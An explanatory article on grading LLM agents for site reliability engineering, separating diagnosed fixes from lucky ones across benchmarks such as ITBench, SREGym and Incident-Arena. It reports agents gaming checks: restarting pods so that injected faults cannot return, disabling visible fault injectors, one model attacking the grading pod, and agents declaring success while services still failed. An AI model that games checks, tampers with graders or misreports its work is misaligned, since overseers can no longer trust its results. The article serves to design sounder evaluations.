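# Accidental and Diagnosed Success in LLM Agent Evaluations: How to Tell Whether a Fix Reflects Understanding of the Failure

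## What separates a diagnosed fix from an accidental one

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. When a service breaks, monitoring software alerts an on-call engineer, who has to find the cause and restore the service, often by undoing a recent change, altering a setting or correcting the code. Researchers and companies now build AI agents for this job. In these agents, a large language model reads logs and measurements, runs commands on the live system, and uses the results to choose the next command.

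An agent that restores a service may have found the cause of the failure, or it may have restarted something or undone the latest change and been lucky. The service works again either way, so telling which happened requires more information than the state of the service.

Most of that information comes from benchmarks, in which researchers break a test system on purpose. They know the cause in advance and can compare it with what the agent reports, which is seldom possible in a real outage. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field. Microsoft's *AIOpsLab* injects faults into live services and gives agents four kinds of task: detecting an incident, locating it, diagnosing its root cause and mitigating it. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) has 42 SRE scenarios based on incidents in its developers' own online products, and scores diagnosis and mitigation separately. *SREGym*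 (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems and requires the agent to submit a written diagnosis and then a finished repair for each.

### Terms

A *fault* is the defect that causes the problem, such as a software bug, a broken disk or a missing setting. Many papers call it the root cause. Clark and colleagues follow a standard model of how computer systems break, in which a fault produces abnormal behavior inside the system, and the behavior spreads and becomes a *failure* once users can see it. A *symptom* is what an observer sees of the failure, such as error messages, slow responses or an alert. Symptoms often appear in components that have no fault themselves but depend on the faulty one.

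The agent's *diagnosis* is its stated account of the fault. *Mitigation* is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the fault. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an SRE agent of that name, gives the example of moving jobs off a faulty machine. The jobs run again, but the machine is still broken, and nobody has had to learn which part failed. Restarts, rollbacks (a return to the previous version) and added capacity are *generic actions*, because an agent can take them without knowing the fault.

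An *outcome check*, which papers often call a mitigation oracle, tests whether the fix worked. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks differ in how strict this check is: a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, in ITBench if the alert clears, and in SREGym if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

### Four runs at the same fault

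Here is a constructed example. An online shop consists of several small services, and one of them, checkout, takes orders. Checkout finds the payment service through an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. Call the variable PAYMENT_ADDR. The latest change to checkout adds a field for discount codes and, by mistake, drops PAYMENT_ADDR. Checkout still starts, but every order fails, because checkout has no address to which it can send the payment request. Checkout also runs close to its memory limit, which looks alarming and does no harm. The outcome check places test orders after the agent has finished and passes the run if they go through. (A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one problem.)

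- Run 1: the agent reports that checkout has lost PAYMENT_ADDR and puts the variable back. Orders go through.
- Run 2: the agent reports that checkout is short of memory and rolls back the latest change. The previous version of checkout has the variable, so orders go through.
- Run 3: the agent reports the missing variable, correctly, but adds it to the shopping-cart service. Orders still fail.
- Run 4: the agent reports that checkout is short of memory and raises the memory limit. Checkout restarts with more memory and still without PAYMENT_ADDR. Orders still fail.

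| | Outcome check passes | Outcome check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis correct** | Run 1: names the variable and restores it (diagnosed success) | Run 3: names the variable, edits the wrong service |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | Run 2: blames memory, rolls back the latest change (undiagnosed success) | Run 4: blames memory, raises the memory limit |

Run 1 is a *diagnosed success*, a run that passes the outcome check with a correct diagnosis. Run 2 also passes, but its diagnosis is wrong, so it is an *undiagnosed success*. It is also an *accidental success* because its agent does not identify the fault at any point in the run.

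Run 2 still repaired the fault. It restored PAYMENT_ADDR, so it would pass even a check as strict as SREGym's, which requires that the fault itself be gone. Such a check catches repairs that only hide a symptom, but it can't detect that the agent in run 2 fixed the system while misdiagnosing the failure. Distinguishing run 2 from run 1 requires grading the diagnosis or examining what the agent knew in some other way.

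This kind of luck may not be rare. Chen and colleagues write that a successful mitigation may not require the root cause, and they list rebooting a component and reverting recent changes as examples. A rollback can have a decent chance of working. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs together accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents. Not every such bug arrives with the latest change, but an agent that rolls back before investigating will sometimes remove a fault it has never seen. If someone had deleted PAYMENT_ADDR by hand a week before the latest change, the same rollback would have left the shop broken.

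Run 4 is modeled on a recorded case. One SREGym problem removes an environment variable from the frontend of a demonstration shop. The agent Stratus mistook a low memory limit on a different component for the cause and raised the limit, which had no effect on the frontend. Claude Code, a coding agent, blamed the shop's tracing infrastructure. Clark and colleagues report that neither agent inspected the frontend in any of its runs on this problem. They describe the habit as greedy, meaning that the agent stops searching once it finds a plausible abnormality and then reads later evidence as support for it.

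The error in run 3 is realistic, because agents can diagnose a fault correctly and still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested the step from diagnosis to repair on 302 incidents in another demonstration shop. Even when a method had named both the right service and the right type of fault, it chose an invalid recovery action in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the method. A typical error was to restart a service when the fault was in how it looked up the addresses of other services. Wrong operations and malformed plans outnumbered wrong targets, so run 3's error, the right operation on the wrong service, is the less common kind. However, "invalid" here means that the action did not match the actions and targets annotated as valid for that incident, which is weaker evidence than trying a repair and seeing it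 fail. Qi and colleagues also created their faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool for deliberate disruption. Clark and colleagues object that such tools inject symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only true remedy is to switch the tool off.

### Two scores do not add up to one

In the table, two of the four runs have a correct diagnosis and two pass the outcome check, but only one does both. The *joint success rate* (SREGym calls it the end-to-end rate) is the share of all runs that are diagnosed successes, which here is 25%. Suppose a second agent had two runs like run 1 and two like run 4. Its diagnosis and outcome rates would also be 50% each, but its joint success rate would be 50%, with no undiagnosed successes. Separate scores for diagnosis and repair therefore cannot distinguish the two agents.

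ITBench's results show how easily diagnosis and mitigation scores can be confused. The best model in the February 2025 version, GPT-4o, diagnosed 13.81% of SRE scenarios and mitigated 11.43%. That version's abstract says agents "resolve" 13.8% of the scenarios, which is the diagnosis figure. In the conference version from later that year, Jha and colleagues report that 11.4% were resolved, which matches the mitigation figure. Neither figure measures how often the agent did both in the same run. If the two rates come from the same runs, the joint success rate could be anything from zero to 11.43%.

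Benchmark designers who want a single score have to decide how much credit a run like run 2 should get, and their choices differ. Fu and colleagues grade only the repair, because automatic text matching of diagnoses proved brittle and a grading rubric would be subjective. Run 2 therefore loses no points relative to run 1 for its diagnosis.

Tian and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their benchmark divides the score for each fault equally among linking the right alerts to an incident, naming the responsible service and what exactly is at fault in it, and repairing the fault. An agent earns each part only if it has earned the ones before. Assume that all four agents in the shop group the alerts correctly. Run 1 then earns full marks and run 4 earns a third. Run 2 also earns only a third because its agent blamed memory, so its working repair gets no credit. Run 3 earns two thirds, more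 than run 2, even though it left the shop broken and run 2 fixed it. That ranking is defensible for a score of how well an agent handles the whole incident, but it would be odd for a score of how many orders the shop can take afterward.

### A fifth run

The two-by-two table doesn't account for time. In run 5 of the shop example, the agent starts as it did in run 4, by submitting a diagnosis of memory shortage and raising the memory limit. It then places an order, sees it fail, reads checkout's configuration, notices that PAYMENT_ADDR is missing and restores it, after which orders go through.

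In SREGym, the agent submits its diagnosis before its repair. A judge model, which is a language model with a checklist, grades the diagnosis as submitted, and the agent never sees the grade. Run 5 therefore has a wrong diagnosis followed by a successful repair, so it counts as an undiagnosed success, in the same cell as run 2.

The agent knew what was wrong by the time it made the edit that worked, so the fix was not accidental. The failed first attempt helped it find out, much as an engineer might rule out memory as the cause by adding some and seeing no change. Every accidental success is undiagnosed, but some undiagnosed successes are not accidental.

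Clark and colleagues ask whether a successful agent did "stumble into a fix without knowing why". Some agents in their runs match a familiar symptom to an action that happens to work, as in run 2. Others see the failure persist, form new hypotheses and correct themselves, as in run 5. The published rates of success after a wrong diagnosis, which range from 22% to 62% across agents and test conditions, combine both kinds of success. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs more than the grades for diagnosis and success, such as the record of the agent's commands or a second diagnosis taken after the repair.

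### What "understanding" can mean in a measurement

Evaluators can measure at least three different things when they say that the agent in run 1 understood the failure and the agent in run 2 did not. A run can have one without the others. Measuring them doesn't require a view on whether language models understand anything in a deeper sense.

A correct account is the easiest to measure. An agent gives one when the fault it states matches the fault the researchers injected, as in runs 1 and 3. This is what the rows of the table record, but an agent can also get it right by guessing. Missing environment variables are common enough that an agent might name one after glancing at the error message, without ever opening checkout's configuration.

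An agent can explain a failure correctly without having gathered evidence for its explanation. It has that evidence if it checked that the variable was missing before settling on that as the cause. Some benchmarks list the observations an investigator needs in each case, and *evidence closure* means that the agent gathered all of them. Fu and colleagues cite a root-cause accuracy of 0.76 and an evidence-closure rate of 0.38 on one such benchmark, Cloud-OpsBench. If both rates cover the same cases, at least half of the correct answers came from agents that had not seen everything needed to confirm them. Some of those agents may have reasoned well from partial evidence rather than guessed, but a correct answer is still poor proof that the agent investigated completely.

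An agent can also have good evidence and still misdiagnose the failure. In another SREGym problem, the researchers set an invalid password on a database, which crashed a service that depends on it. Agents saw that the network connection to the database worked while the application's own connection failed, which points to a login problem. In one run, the agent raised the password setting several times as a possible cause but still attributed the crash to memory.

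In the remaining sense, a fix is diagnosed if the action depends on the diagnosis, so that the agent would have acted differently had it believed something else. To restore PAYMENT_ADDR by hand, the agent in run 1 had to know which variable was missing, from which service, and what value it should hold. With a different belief, it would very likely have made a different edit and left the shop broken. A rollback requires none of that knowledge. In a variant of run 1, the agent could name PAYMENT_ADDR correctly, on good evidence, but roll back the latest change because it begins every repair that way. The run would pass the outcome check and count as a diagnosed success in the joint success rate, even though the agent would also have fixed the shop if it had blamed memory. Grading the diagnosis and outcome of a single run cannot reveal this. An evaluator has to change what the agent believes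 about the fault and see whether the repair changes too.

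## Decide whether the fix must rest on a diagnosis

In run 2 of the shop example, the agent blamed memory, rolled back the latest change and got orders going through again. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A shop owner who is losing sales every minute may not care what the agent believed, but a developer who has to release the same change again next week will care.

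The textbook order puts diagnosis before mitigation. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud incidents, describes four stages (detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation), in which engineers choose the mitigation based on the root cause they found. Chen and colleagues disagree in the Stratus paper, writing that root-cause analysis is "not on the critical path of mitigation", because teams usually do it offline, while users have no service until somebody mitigates the failure. Even so, Stratus runs a diagnosis agent first and passes its findings to the agent that makes the repair.

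### The case for acting first

This argument long predates AI agents. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues observed that operators of large internet services can't stop to diagnose a failure while it is happening, and that a reboot fixes many failures whose cause nobody knows. A reboot frees leaked memory and returns a program to its starting state, which is often the state that developers understand and test best. The researchers proposed rebooting single components instead of the whole application, and tested this by injecting faults into an auction site.

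Restarting the whole server process made 3,917 user requests fail on average. Rebooting one component made 78 fail and took less than a second. When a fault was injected into the busiest component and left alone, 102 requests failed in the first second. Spending a second on diagnosis therefore lost about as many requests as a reboot, which might have solved the problem. Fifty component reboots would make 3,900 requests fail, about the same as one full restart. So even if 49 of every 50 alarms were false, rebooting a component at each alarm would do no more damage than a full restart for each real failure.

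These numbers depend on the design of the application. Candea and colleagues had rewritten the auction site to keep all important data outside the components, whereas suddenly rebooting an ordinary program can lose data. Rebooting a single component also takes a more precise diagnosis than restarting everything, because the agent or operator has to know which component contains the fault, though not what the fault is.

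An article on "generic mitigations" that O'Reilly published with Google similarly argues that engineers don't need to understand an outage fully before they act, but do need to know what kind of failure it is. Suppose a new release causes errors on one instance of a service, and the engineer moves traffic to another instance. The errors return half an hour later, when that instance receives the same release.

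### What engineers do in production

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified how high-severity incidents at Microsoft ended:

| Mitigation | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised steps against the symptom | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% |
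| Infrastructure action (added capacity, restart or rebuild, moving traffic) | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%. Rollbacks and infrastructure actions, most of which count as generic actions, together ended 27.3%. Restarts and rebuilds were rare, at 3.1%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, improvised steps accounted for 54.7%. Rollback was more common in an earlier study of 152 incident reports from a large cloud service, at 22.4% of mitigations, according to *How to fight production incidents* (2023), a talk about the study.

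We can't tell from the type of action what the engineers knew when they took it. In one improvised fix at Microsoft, engineers found and blocked a user who was getting around a limit on batch sizes, which takes a fairly good diagnosis. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident response, found that all but one of the mitigations it analyzed appeared to address the immediate root cause. Responders deployed a corrected version in seven of the study's incidents and rolled back in five. The production data show that engineers often stop the damage before anyone repairs the code, but they are weaker evidence that engineers act without a diagnosis.

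### What a fix without a diagnosis leaves behind

In run 2, the rollback also removed the new field for discount codes. The developers still want that field, and the agent has told them that checkout ran out of memory, so they add memory and release the change again. The change still lacks PAYMENT_ADDR, so orders fail a second time.

Fu and colleagues test for this kind of relapse by restarting the repaired service or repeating the fault's trigger. Agents failed 1,948 runs, and in 782 of these the repair was in place when the agent declared itself finished but did not last. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs. They declared the job complete in 549 of those, and only 15 passed. Because Fu and colleagues don't grade diagnoses, we can't tell how many of these agents had misunderstood the fault. Some may have known what was wrong but changed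 a setting that a restart resets.

A generic action can also destroy evidence. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* explains that rebooting works partly because it discards corrupted temporary state, which may be the cause of the failure. After the reboot, engineers can no longer examine that state.

Rollbacks are different because they can produce evidence about the cause. *Failures and Fixes* describes responders who wished they had rolled back a change, which would have fixed the problem and "given information about root cause". If the failure stops after a rollback, the change was probably involved, and if it continues, the change is a less likely explanation, or at least not the only one. An agent can therefore roll back a change before it has a diagnosis and still learn from the result, if it saves the relevant logs and states in advance what it expects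 to happen. *Debug production safely*, a practical guide, recommends both and estimates that they take ninety seconds.

The most avoidable harm comes from reporting a guess as a finding. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta and leaves the mitigation to engineers. The paper points out that when the agent doesn't resolve an investigation, the engineer still has to look for the cause, but a plausible, unsupported answer can send the engineer in the wrong direction and delay the repair.

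An incomplete answer can still be useful. Diviner named the exact root cause in 45% of scored investigations, but gave what Ghosh and colleagues call a useful direction in 60%, for example by identifying the right subsystem or ruling out an alternative. When engineers had its help, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter, although this comparison was observational and other differences between the incidents may explain part of the reduction. By this reasoning, the agent in run 2 would have done better to report "cause unknown, rolled back the latest change".

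### A failure that agents could fix but not explain

A *metastable failure* continues after the event that started it has ended. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the usual example, a retry storm, in a small model. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. Twenty overdue requests therefore add five resends per step, which uses up the spare capacity. If a brief surge in demand leaves a larger backlog, the overload sustains itself, because the server spends its time answering copies of requests it has already answered.

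A restart can break this cycle even if nobody knows that it exists. *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), which summarizes a survey that found 21 such outages among 600 public incident reports, describes reboots as an indirect way of shedding load. Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that only drastic steps such as restarts tend to stop a live metastable failure, and attribute this to a focus on symptoms. An engineer who understands the cause better has better remedies. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, making clients wait longer after each failed attempt eliminates the failure. Having the server answer original requests before resent ones can also eliminate it, without the extra waiting.

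SREGym includes problems with metastable failures. In one, Clark and colleagues set a hotel-booking application to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. They send it 3,000 requests per second and then briefly overload the processor, so the calls time out and the application retries them all at once. Clark and colleagues describe their metastable problems as combining an application setting that starts the decline, such as a bad retry policy, with a limit on processor time or memory that leaves the system little room to recover. The limit produces no errors, so an agent will find it only by reading the deployment configuration. The intended repair is to work out how the setting and the limit interact, remove the limit and restart the application.

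Agents reliably found the application setting but almost never the limit. In one run, the coding agent Codex found the limit but attributed the whole failure to it and dismissed the setting. No agent identified the interaction between the two, yet some restored the service by correcting the setting and restarting, which cleared the accumulated traffic.

These repairs were less accidental than the rollback in run 2, because the agents knew part of the cause and acted on it. How much they left unrepaired depends partly on what counts as the root cause. In a passage quoted on Marc's Blog (2021), Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the concept of metastable failures, say the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure, rather than the event that triggers it. On that view, an agent that corrects the retry policy has removed an important part of the root cause, because retries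 keep the loop going. But the limit remains, and something else that increases the load could push the system back into the same state.

In another of these problems, an application setting made programs clean up their memory far too often. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed changes to it. It never looked at the memory setting or restarted anything. Its wrong diagnosis led it away from the steps that had worked for other agents.

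### Acting without supervision

An operator who lets an agent act alone has to worry about failed repairs as well as successful ones. Stratus limits the damage without requiring a correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system state *s* as

μ(*s*) = *w*₁ · (alerts) + *w*₂ · (broken service guarantees) + *w*₃ · (unhealthy machines),

where each *w* is a positive weight. Before a repair, Stratus records the state of the system. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay, and otherwise Stratus undoes them. In one of their illustrations, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo step brings it back to 15.

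This protects against repairs that make things measurably worse, but not against a repair that silences an alert and leaves the fault in place, because that also lowers the score. The guarantee also depends on undoing actions perfectly, which Chen and colleagues concede is hard when an action affects application data or anything outside the system. When the agent can't undo an action, a correct diagnosis beforehand is the better safeguard.

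### Rewarding agents in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a task many times, and training makes the behavior that was rewarded more likely. If the only reward is for passing the outcome check, runs 1 and 2 get the same reward. An agent trained on many faults introduced by the latest change could learn to roll back before investigating, or without investigating at all, and would then fail on faults older than that change. This matters for SREGym, which Clark and colleagues want to develop into a training environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a similar problem in code repair, where agents could satisfy a test-based reward without deriving the repair from the bug report, for instance by recovering a leaked solution.

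Recent papers on training agents to diagnose failures differ in how much the reward depends on the investigation. *TRACE* (2026) rewards the final answer. A wrong cause earns no credit for attribution, and the evidence the agent collected does not affect the reward. *OpsLLM* (2026) also scores the reasoning from 0 to 5, but in its final scheme only if the agent has named the right component and type of fault. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents based on Digital-Twin MDP* (2026) ranks runs partly by how accurately the agent traced the path from symptom to cause, and reports that this added value beyond success or failure.

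The clearest numbers come from data pipelines. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gave credit for inspecting relevant evidence as well as for the right answer, and kept correct but unsupported answers out of the training pool. On held-out cases, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers with enough evidence behind them rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Together, these figures mean that well-supported correct diagnoses rose from about 24% of all cases to about 35%, while correct diagnoses without enough evidence fell from about 5% to 2%. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding evidence from that of additional practice. All four projects reward diagnoses, not repairs, so agents that repair live services may respond differently.

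### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | What the diagnosis must provide | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Restore service now | The kind of failure and its rough location, enough to choose a safe action. The exact fault can wait. | Run 2 is good enough, but its agent should have reported the cause as unknown. |
| Prevent recurrence | A correct and complete account of the fault and of any condition that helps to sustain the failure. It can come after service is back. | Someone must discover that the change drops PAYMENT_ADDR before releasing it again. |
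| Permit unsupervised action | For actions that the agent can fully undo, a rough diagnosis together with limits on the damage. For other actions, a correct diagnosis with evidence, before the agent acts. | The agent may roll back checkout alone, but not delete order records because it suspects that they are corrupt. |
| Reward training runs | A correct diagnosis, supported by what the agent inspected, in the same run as a successful repair. | Run 1 must earn more than run 2. |

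## Build an outcome check that exposes superficial fixes

All these purposes depend on the outcome check. If the check in the shop example tested only whether checkout was running, run 4 would pass, although its agent blamed memory and no order went through. An evaluator would record a failed repair as an undiagnosed success.

### What common checks observe

In code repair, the outcome check is usually a test suite. Benchmarks for live services vary in what they check, and each kind of check lets some superficial fixes through. The fixes in this table are invented examples for the shop.

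| The check passes if | Superficial fix that passes |
|---|---|
| Every service is up (AIOpsLab) | None is needed. Checkout starts without PAYMENT_ADDR, so an agent that does nothing passes. |
| The alert has cleared (ITBench) | Take checkout offline. No orders arrive, so the alert for failed orders stops. |
| User requests succeed | Make checkout skip the payment step. Orders go through and nobody pays. |
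| The fault is gone and the system is healthy (SREGym) | Add PAYMENT_ADDR to the running service but not to the files from which developers build releases. The next release drops it again. |

The first weakness also appears in practice. In the Stratus paper, Chen and colleagues describe an AIOpsLab problem in which a service starts with the wrong program file. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus detected the failure because it sends its own test requests as well as checking alerts and component health. It then found and replaced the wrong file, and none of the next 120 requests failed. Chen and colleagues call each of these three signals weak by itself and have Stratus stop only when all three are good.

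Successful requests can also mislead if the check is too short. Fu and colleagues altered one of their tasks so that a process outside the agent's reach restored the fault about once a second, and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write succeeded before the fault returned. The benchmark's outcome checks failed all 11. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs, so it could make the repair, but its test was too brief to show when the repair had not lasted.

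### Eight problems that a restart solved

The best-documented superficial fix comes from ITBench. Like most benchmarks in this field, ITBench runs its test systems on Kubernetes, software that manages services in small units called *pods* and replaces any pod that stops.

Chen and colleagues gave Stratus 18 ITBench mitigation problems. With GPT-4o as its model, it solved nine, or 50%. They list ITBench's own agent at 9.2% with the same model. They then read the run records and found that in eight problems Stratus had taken advantage of how the benchmark injects faults. Stratus restarted the failing pods one by one. The injector could not match the new pods to the originals, so the faults did not come back and the alerts cleared.

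Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work in reality, especially when the fault is a wrong setting or defective hardware. In the shop, PAYMENT_ADDR is missing from the configuration that Kubernetes uses to create every checkout pod. However many times an agent restarts checkout, each new pod will lack the variable.

Faults that survive a restart would have improved ITBench at least as much as a stricter check. The current check is mainly whether alerts are absent right after a repair, and Clark and colleagues blame it when they write that a loop of restarts clears the alert in these eight problems "without fixing the defect". But if the fault disappeared along with the old pod, as Chen and colleagues report, the repair would also have passed a check for the fault itself, or one that restarted the pod again.

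In another experiment, Chen and colleagues switched off Stratus's undo step. Its success rate fell from 69.2% to 23.1% on AIOpsLab but stayed at 50% on ITBench, which is a warning sign. They explain that restarts cleared the alerts on ITBench, so Stratus seldom needed riskier changes that might have to be undone. When Stratus had only one attempt per problem, it solved 11.1% on ITBench, which suggests that it often restarted after something else had failed.

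### Faults that agents can see or switch off

Chaos Mesh and similar tools cause a related problem because they create symptoms without a defect to repair. Clark and colleagues report that 6 of 36 ITBench SRE scenarios rely on Chaos Mesh. An outcome check for such a scenario can reward an agent for switching off the tool or escaping its reach, but neither action has a counterpart in a real outage.

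According to Clark and colleagues, fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods that an agent can find and disable. An agent that can see the injector therefore doesn't need to investigate the failure.

Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, show that a visible injector distorts diagnosis scores too. They built an agent that diagnoses recorded ITBench incidents from a map of the system's components. In the Chaos Mesh incidents, the correct answer is the Chaos Mesh object itself, which appears on the map. The agent solved all five Chaos Mesh incidents in their comparison, both with and without hints about particular kinds of fault in its instructions. Removing the hints lowered its average score over 19 incidents from 0.95 to 0.70. They conclude that the five successes reflect the agent's ability to pick out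 the injector, not its ability to trace symptoms to a hidden cause.

Kuvshinova and Jin also tried hiding the injector and asking the agent for the first affected service instead. The agent found it in 8 of 12 incidents. They ran each incident only once, defined the correct answers themselves, and had also changed how the agent traces a failure through the system, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

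The grading system needs the same protection as the injector. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues forgot to tell agents how to submit their work. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading pod and ran its own code there.

SREGym addresses these problems in three ways:

- Clark and colleagues inject defects, for example by changing the Kubernetes configuration or making the operating system's read operations fail. Their list of injectors does still include killing a process and overloading hardware, which are close to what chaos tools do.
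- They hide the injection machinery behind a proxy, so that agents can't find it and switch it off.
- They write a separate outcome check for each problem. It uses both the success rate of user requests and the state of the components, and does not rely on alerts.

For metastable failures, the check also has to run for a while, because a system that has just been restarted may look healthy and then fail again. Fu and colleagues found no fixed waiting period or restart in the general description of SREGym's checks, although they note that user traffic continues while the check runs.

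### Test the repair under traffic and after a restart

Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena, released in October 2026, to catch repairs that don't last. Its 20 tasks use three applications: a workplace chat system modeled on Slack, a business management system and an online store. The agent has an hour for each task and limited permissions. Its repair must then pass two gates, both hidden from the agent.

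The *outcome gate* keeps sending traffic for 180 seconds after the agent stops. It measures error rate, delay and the share of useful responses, and compares them with limits that Fu and colleagues derived from the healthy system before testing any agent. The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, then checks that the repair is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allows and left protected data intact.

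These gates would catch most of the superficial fixes in the shop. Taking checkout offline fails the outcome gate because no order succeeds. Skipping payment fails the safety gate if the task lists the payment step as one to preserve. Adding PAYMENT_ADDR only to the running service fails if the gate includes rebuilding and re-releasing checkout, though a plain restart might not reveal the problem. Evaluators therefore have to choose which event to repeat based on the fault. On ITBench, a second restart would have revealed nothing, but injecting the same fault into the new pod would have brought the failure back.

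The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its runs according to the abstract, but 60.0% according to a chart elsewhere in the paper. Across all 3,000 runs, 1,139 passed both gates and 625 failed both. The other 1,236 passed only one gate, so using either gate alone would have accepted more repairs, with 2,129 runs passing under one and 1,385 under the other. The paper is inconsistent about which gate was more lenient. Its table of verdicts appears to show 246 runs that failed only the outcome gate, but the text reports at least 340.

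Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures by what went wrong. A run can appear in more than one row, and their total of 1,948 failures doesn't quite match the 1,861 that the gate verdicts imply.

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The fault (302) or damage it had caused (507) was still there | 809 |
| The repair was in place at first but did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
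| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps before declaring that it had finished | 317 |

The 782 short-lived repairs are the clearest superficial fixes, because a check when the agent finished would have found the change in place. Few of them look deliberate. Fu and colleagues had four language models search the records for exploits, which include knowingly passing off a temporary recovery as a lasting repair. Each model classified between 0% and 3.2% of the 2,272 runs that all four judged as exploits. The models disagreed much more about milder grounds for suspicion, so these figures are rough.

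A strict check also fails agents that found the right repair. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the known solution, but only 966 of these runs passed. In 340 of the 672 that failed, the agent made no forbidden change and the repair held, but the system did not recover in time. Sometimes the agent stopped while a backlog was still clearing, but more often it left damage such as duplicate records. Other agents spoiled a good repair, for example by correctly raising the database connection limit and then raising it too far. A failed run on Incident-Arena is therefore poor evidence that the agent misunderstood the fault.

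### Run three controls before testing agents

An evaluator can find many faulty checks before any agent takes the test, by running each problem three times with no language model involved.

The first test is to inject the failure, leave it unfixed, and run the check, which should fail. If it passes, either the injection did not work, the check can't detect the failure, or the system recovers by itself, as happened in 19.7% of the Microsoft incidents. In the shop, this run would immediately expose a check that tests only whether every service is up.

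The next step is to apply the known solution and confirm that the check passes. If it doesn't, the check is too strict or something else in the test system is broken, and agents will fail however well they diagnose the fault. Incident-Arena includes both controls in every experiment. In the published experiment, doing nothing scored 0 and the known solution scored 1 on all 20 tasks. Fu and colleagues compared their benchmark with twelve others, including AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym, and found none that stated both requirements for every task.

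The first two controls would have missed ITBench's restart problem, because doing nothing leaves the alert on and a proper repair clears it. The third control, meant for such cases, is a fixed script that restarts whatever is failing, rolls back the latest change and adds capacity, without investigating anything. If the script passes, the problem can't separate agents that understood the fault from agents that didn't. Incident-Arena has no control of this kind, although Fu and colleagues did have other agents look for ways to cheat on each task.

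Tian and colleagues included such a script, called Runbook, among the ten methods they tested on SRE-Marathon. The benchmark injects about sixty faults over an hour and removes each after four to twelve minutes, so around six are active at once. Runbook looks up each alert in a fixed table. It rolls a service back if the alert concerns errors or delays, adds capacity if the service is unavailable or overloaded, and restarts it in most other cases. Its diagnosis also comes from the table and consists of the service named in the alert and a standard category of fault.

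Runbook came second to Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules and uses a language model to plan the repair. These are some of the results, averaged over three applications. The last column shows the harm to users as a percentage of the harm when nobody did anything, so 100% means no improvement.

| Method | Score out of 100 | Faults diagnosed | Faults repaired | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
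| Keep-agent (Kimi K2.5) | 41.3 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Runbook (no model) | 33.5 | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 20.4 | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Code (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 14.3 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 80.7% |

Runbook repaired 2.4% of the faults, or about four in all, and no method repaired a larger share. SRE-Marathon counts a repair only if the symptoms stay away until the benchmark itself removes the fault, so a restart followed by a relapse does not count. The pace of the test also contributes to the low repair rates. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried three other changes before the correct rollback, which came too late to take effect.

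Runbook left users slightly worse off than doing nothing, so its high score doesn't justify putting it in charge of a service. It is very informative as a control, though, because it named the right service and the right part of it for more than a third of the faults without reading a single log. A diagnosis rate of 30% on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that an agent investigated. Runbook's few repairs were also lucky. Tian and colleagues report that only Keep-agent completed all three stages (linking the alerts, diagnosis and repair) for any fault, so every fault that Runbook repaired was one it had failed to diagnose or to link to its alerts.

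### Discount what a script can solve

Once the third control has identified the problems that a script solves, an evaluator can set them aside and calculate the agent's success rate on the rest:

adjusted rate = (problems the agent solved and the script did not) / (problems the script did not solve).

Stratus solved 9 of 18 ITBench problems, and restarts account for eight of those successes. Excluding those eight problems lowers its success rate from 50% to 10% (1 of 10). A script that solved the same eight would score 44% on the full set, far above the 9.2% listed for ITBench's own agent.

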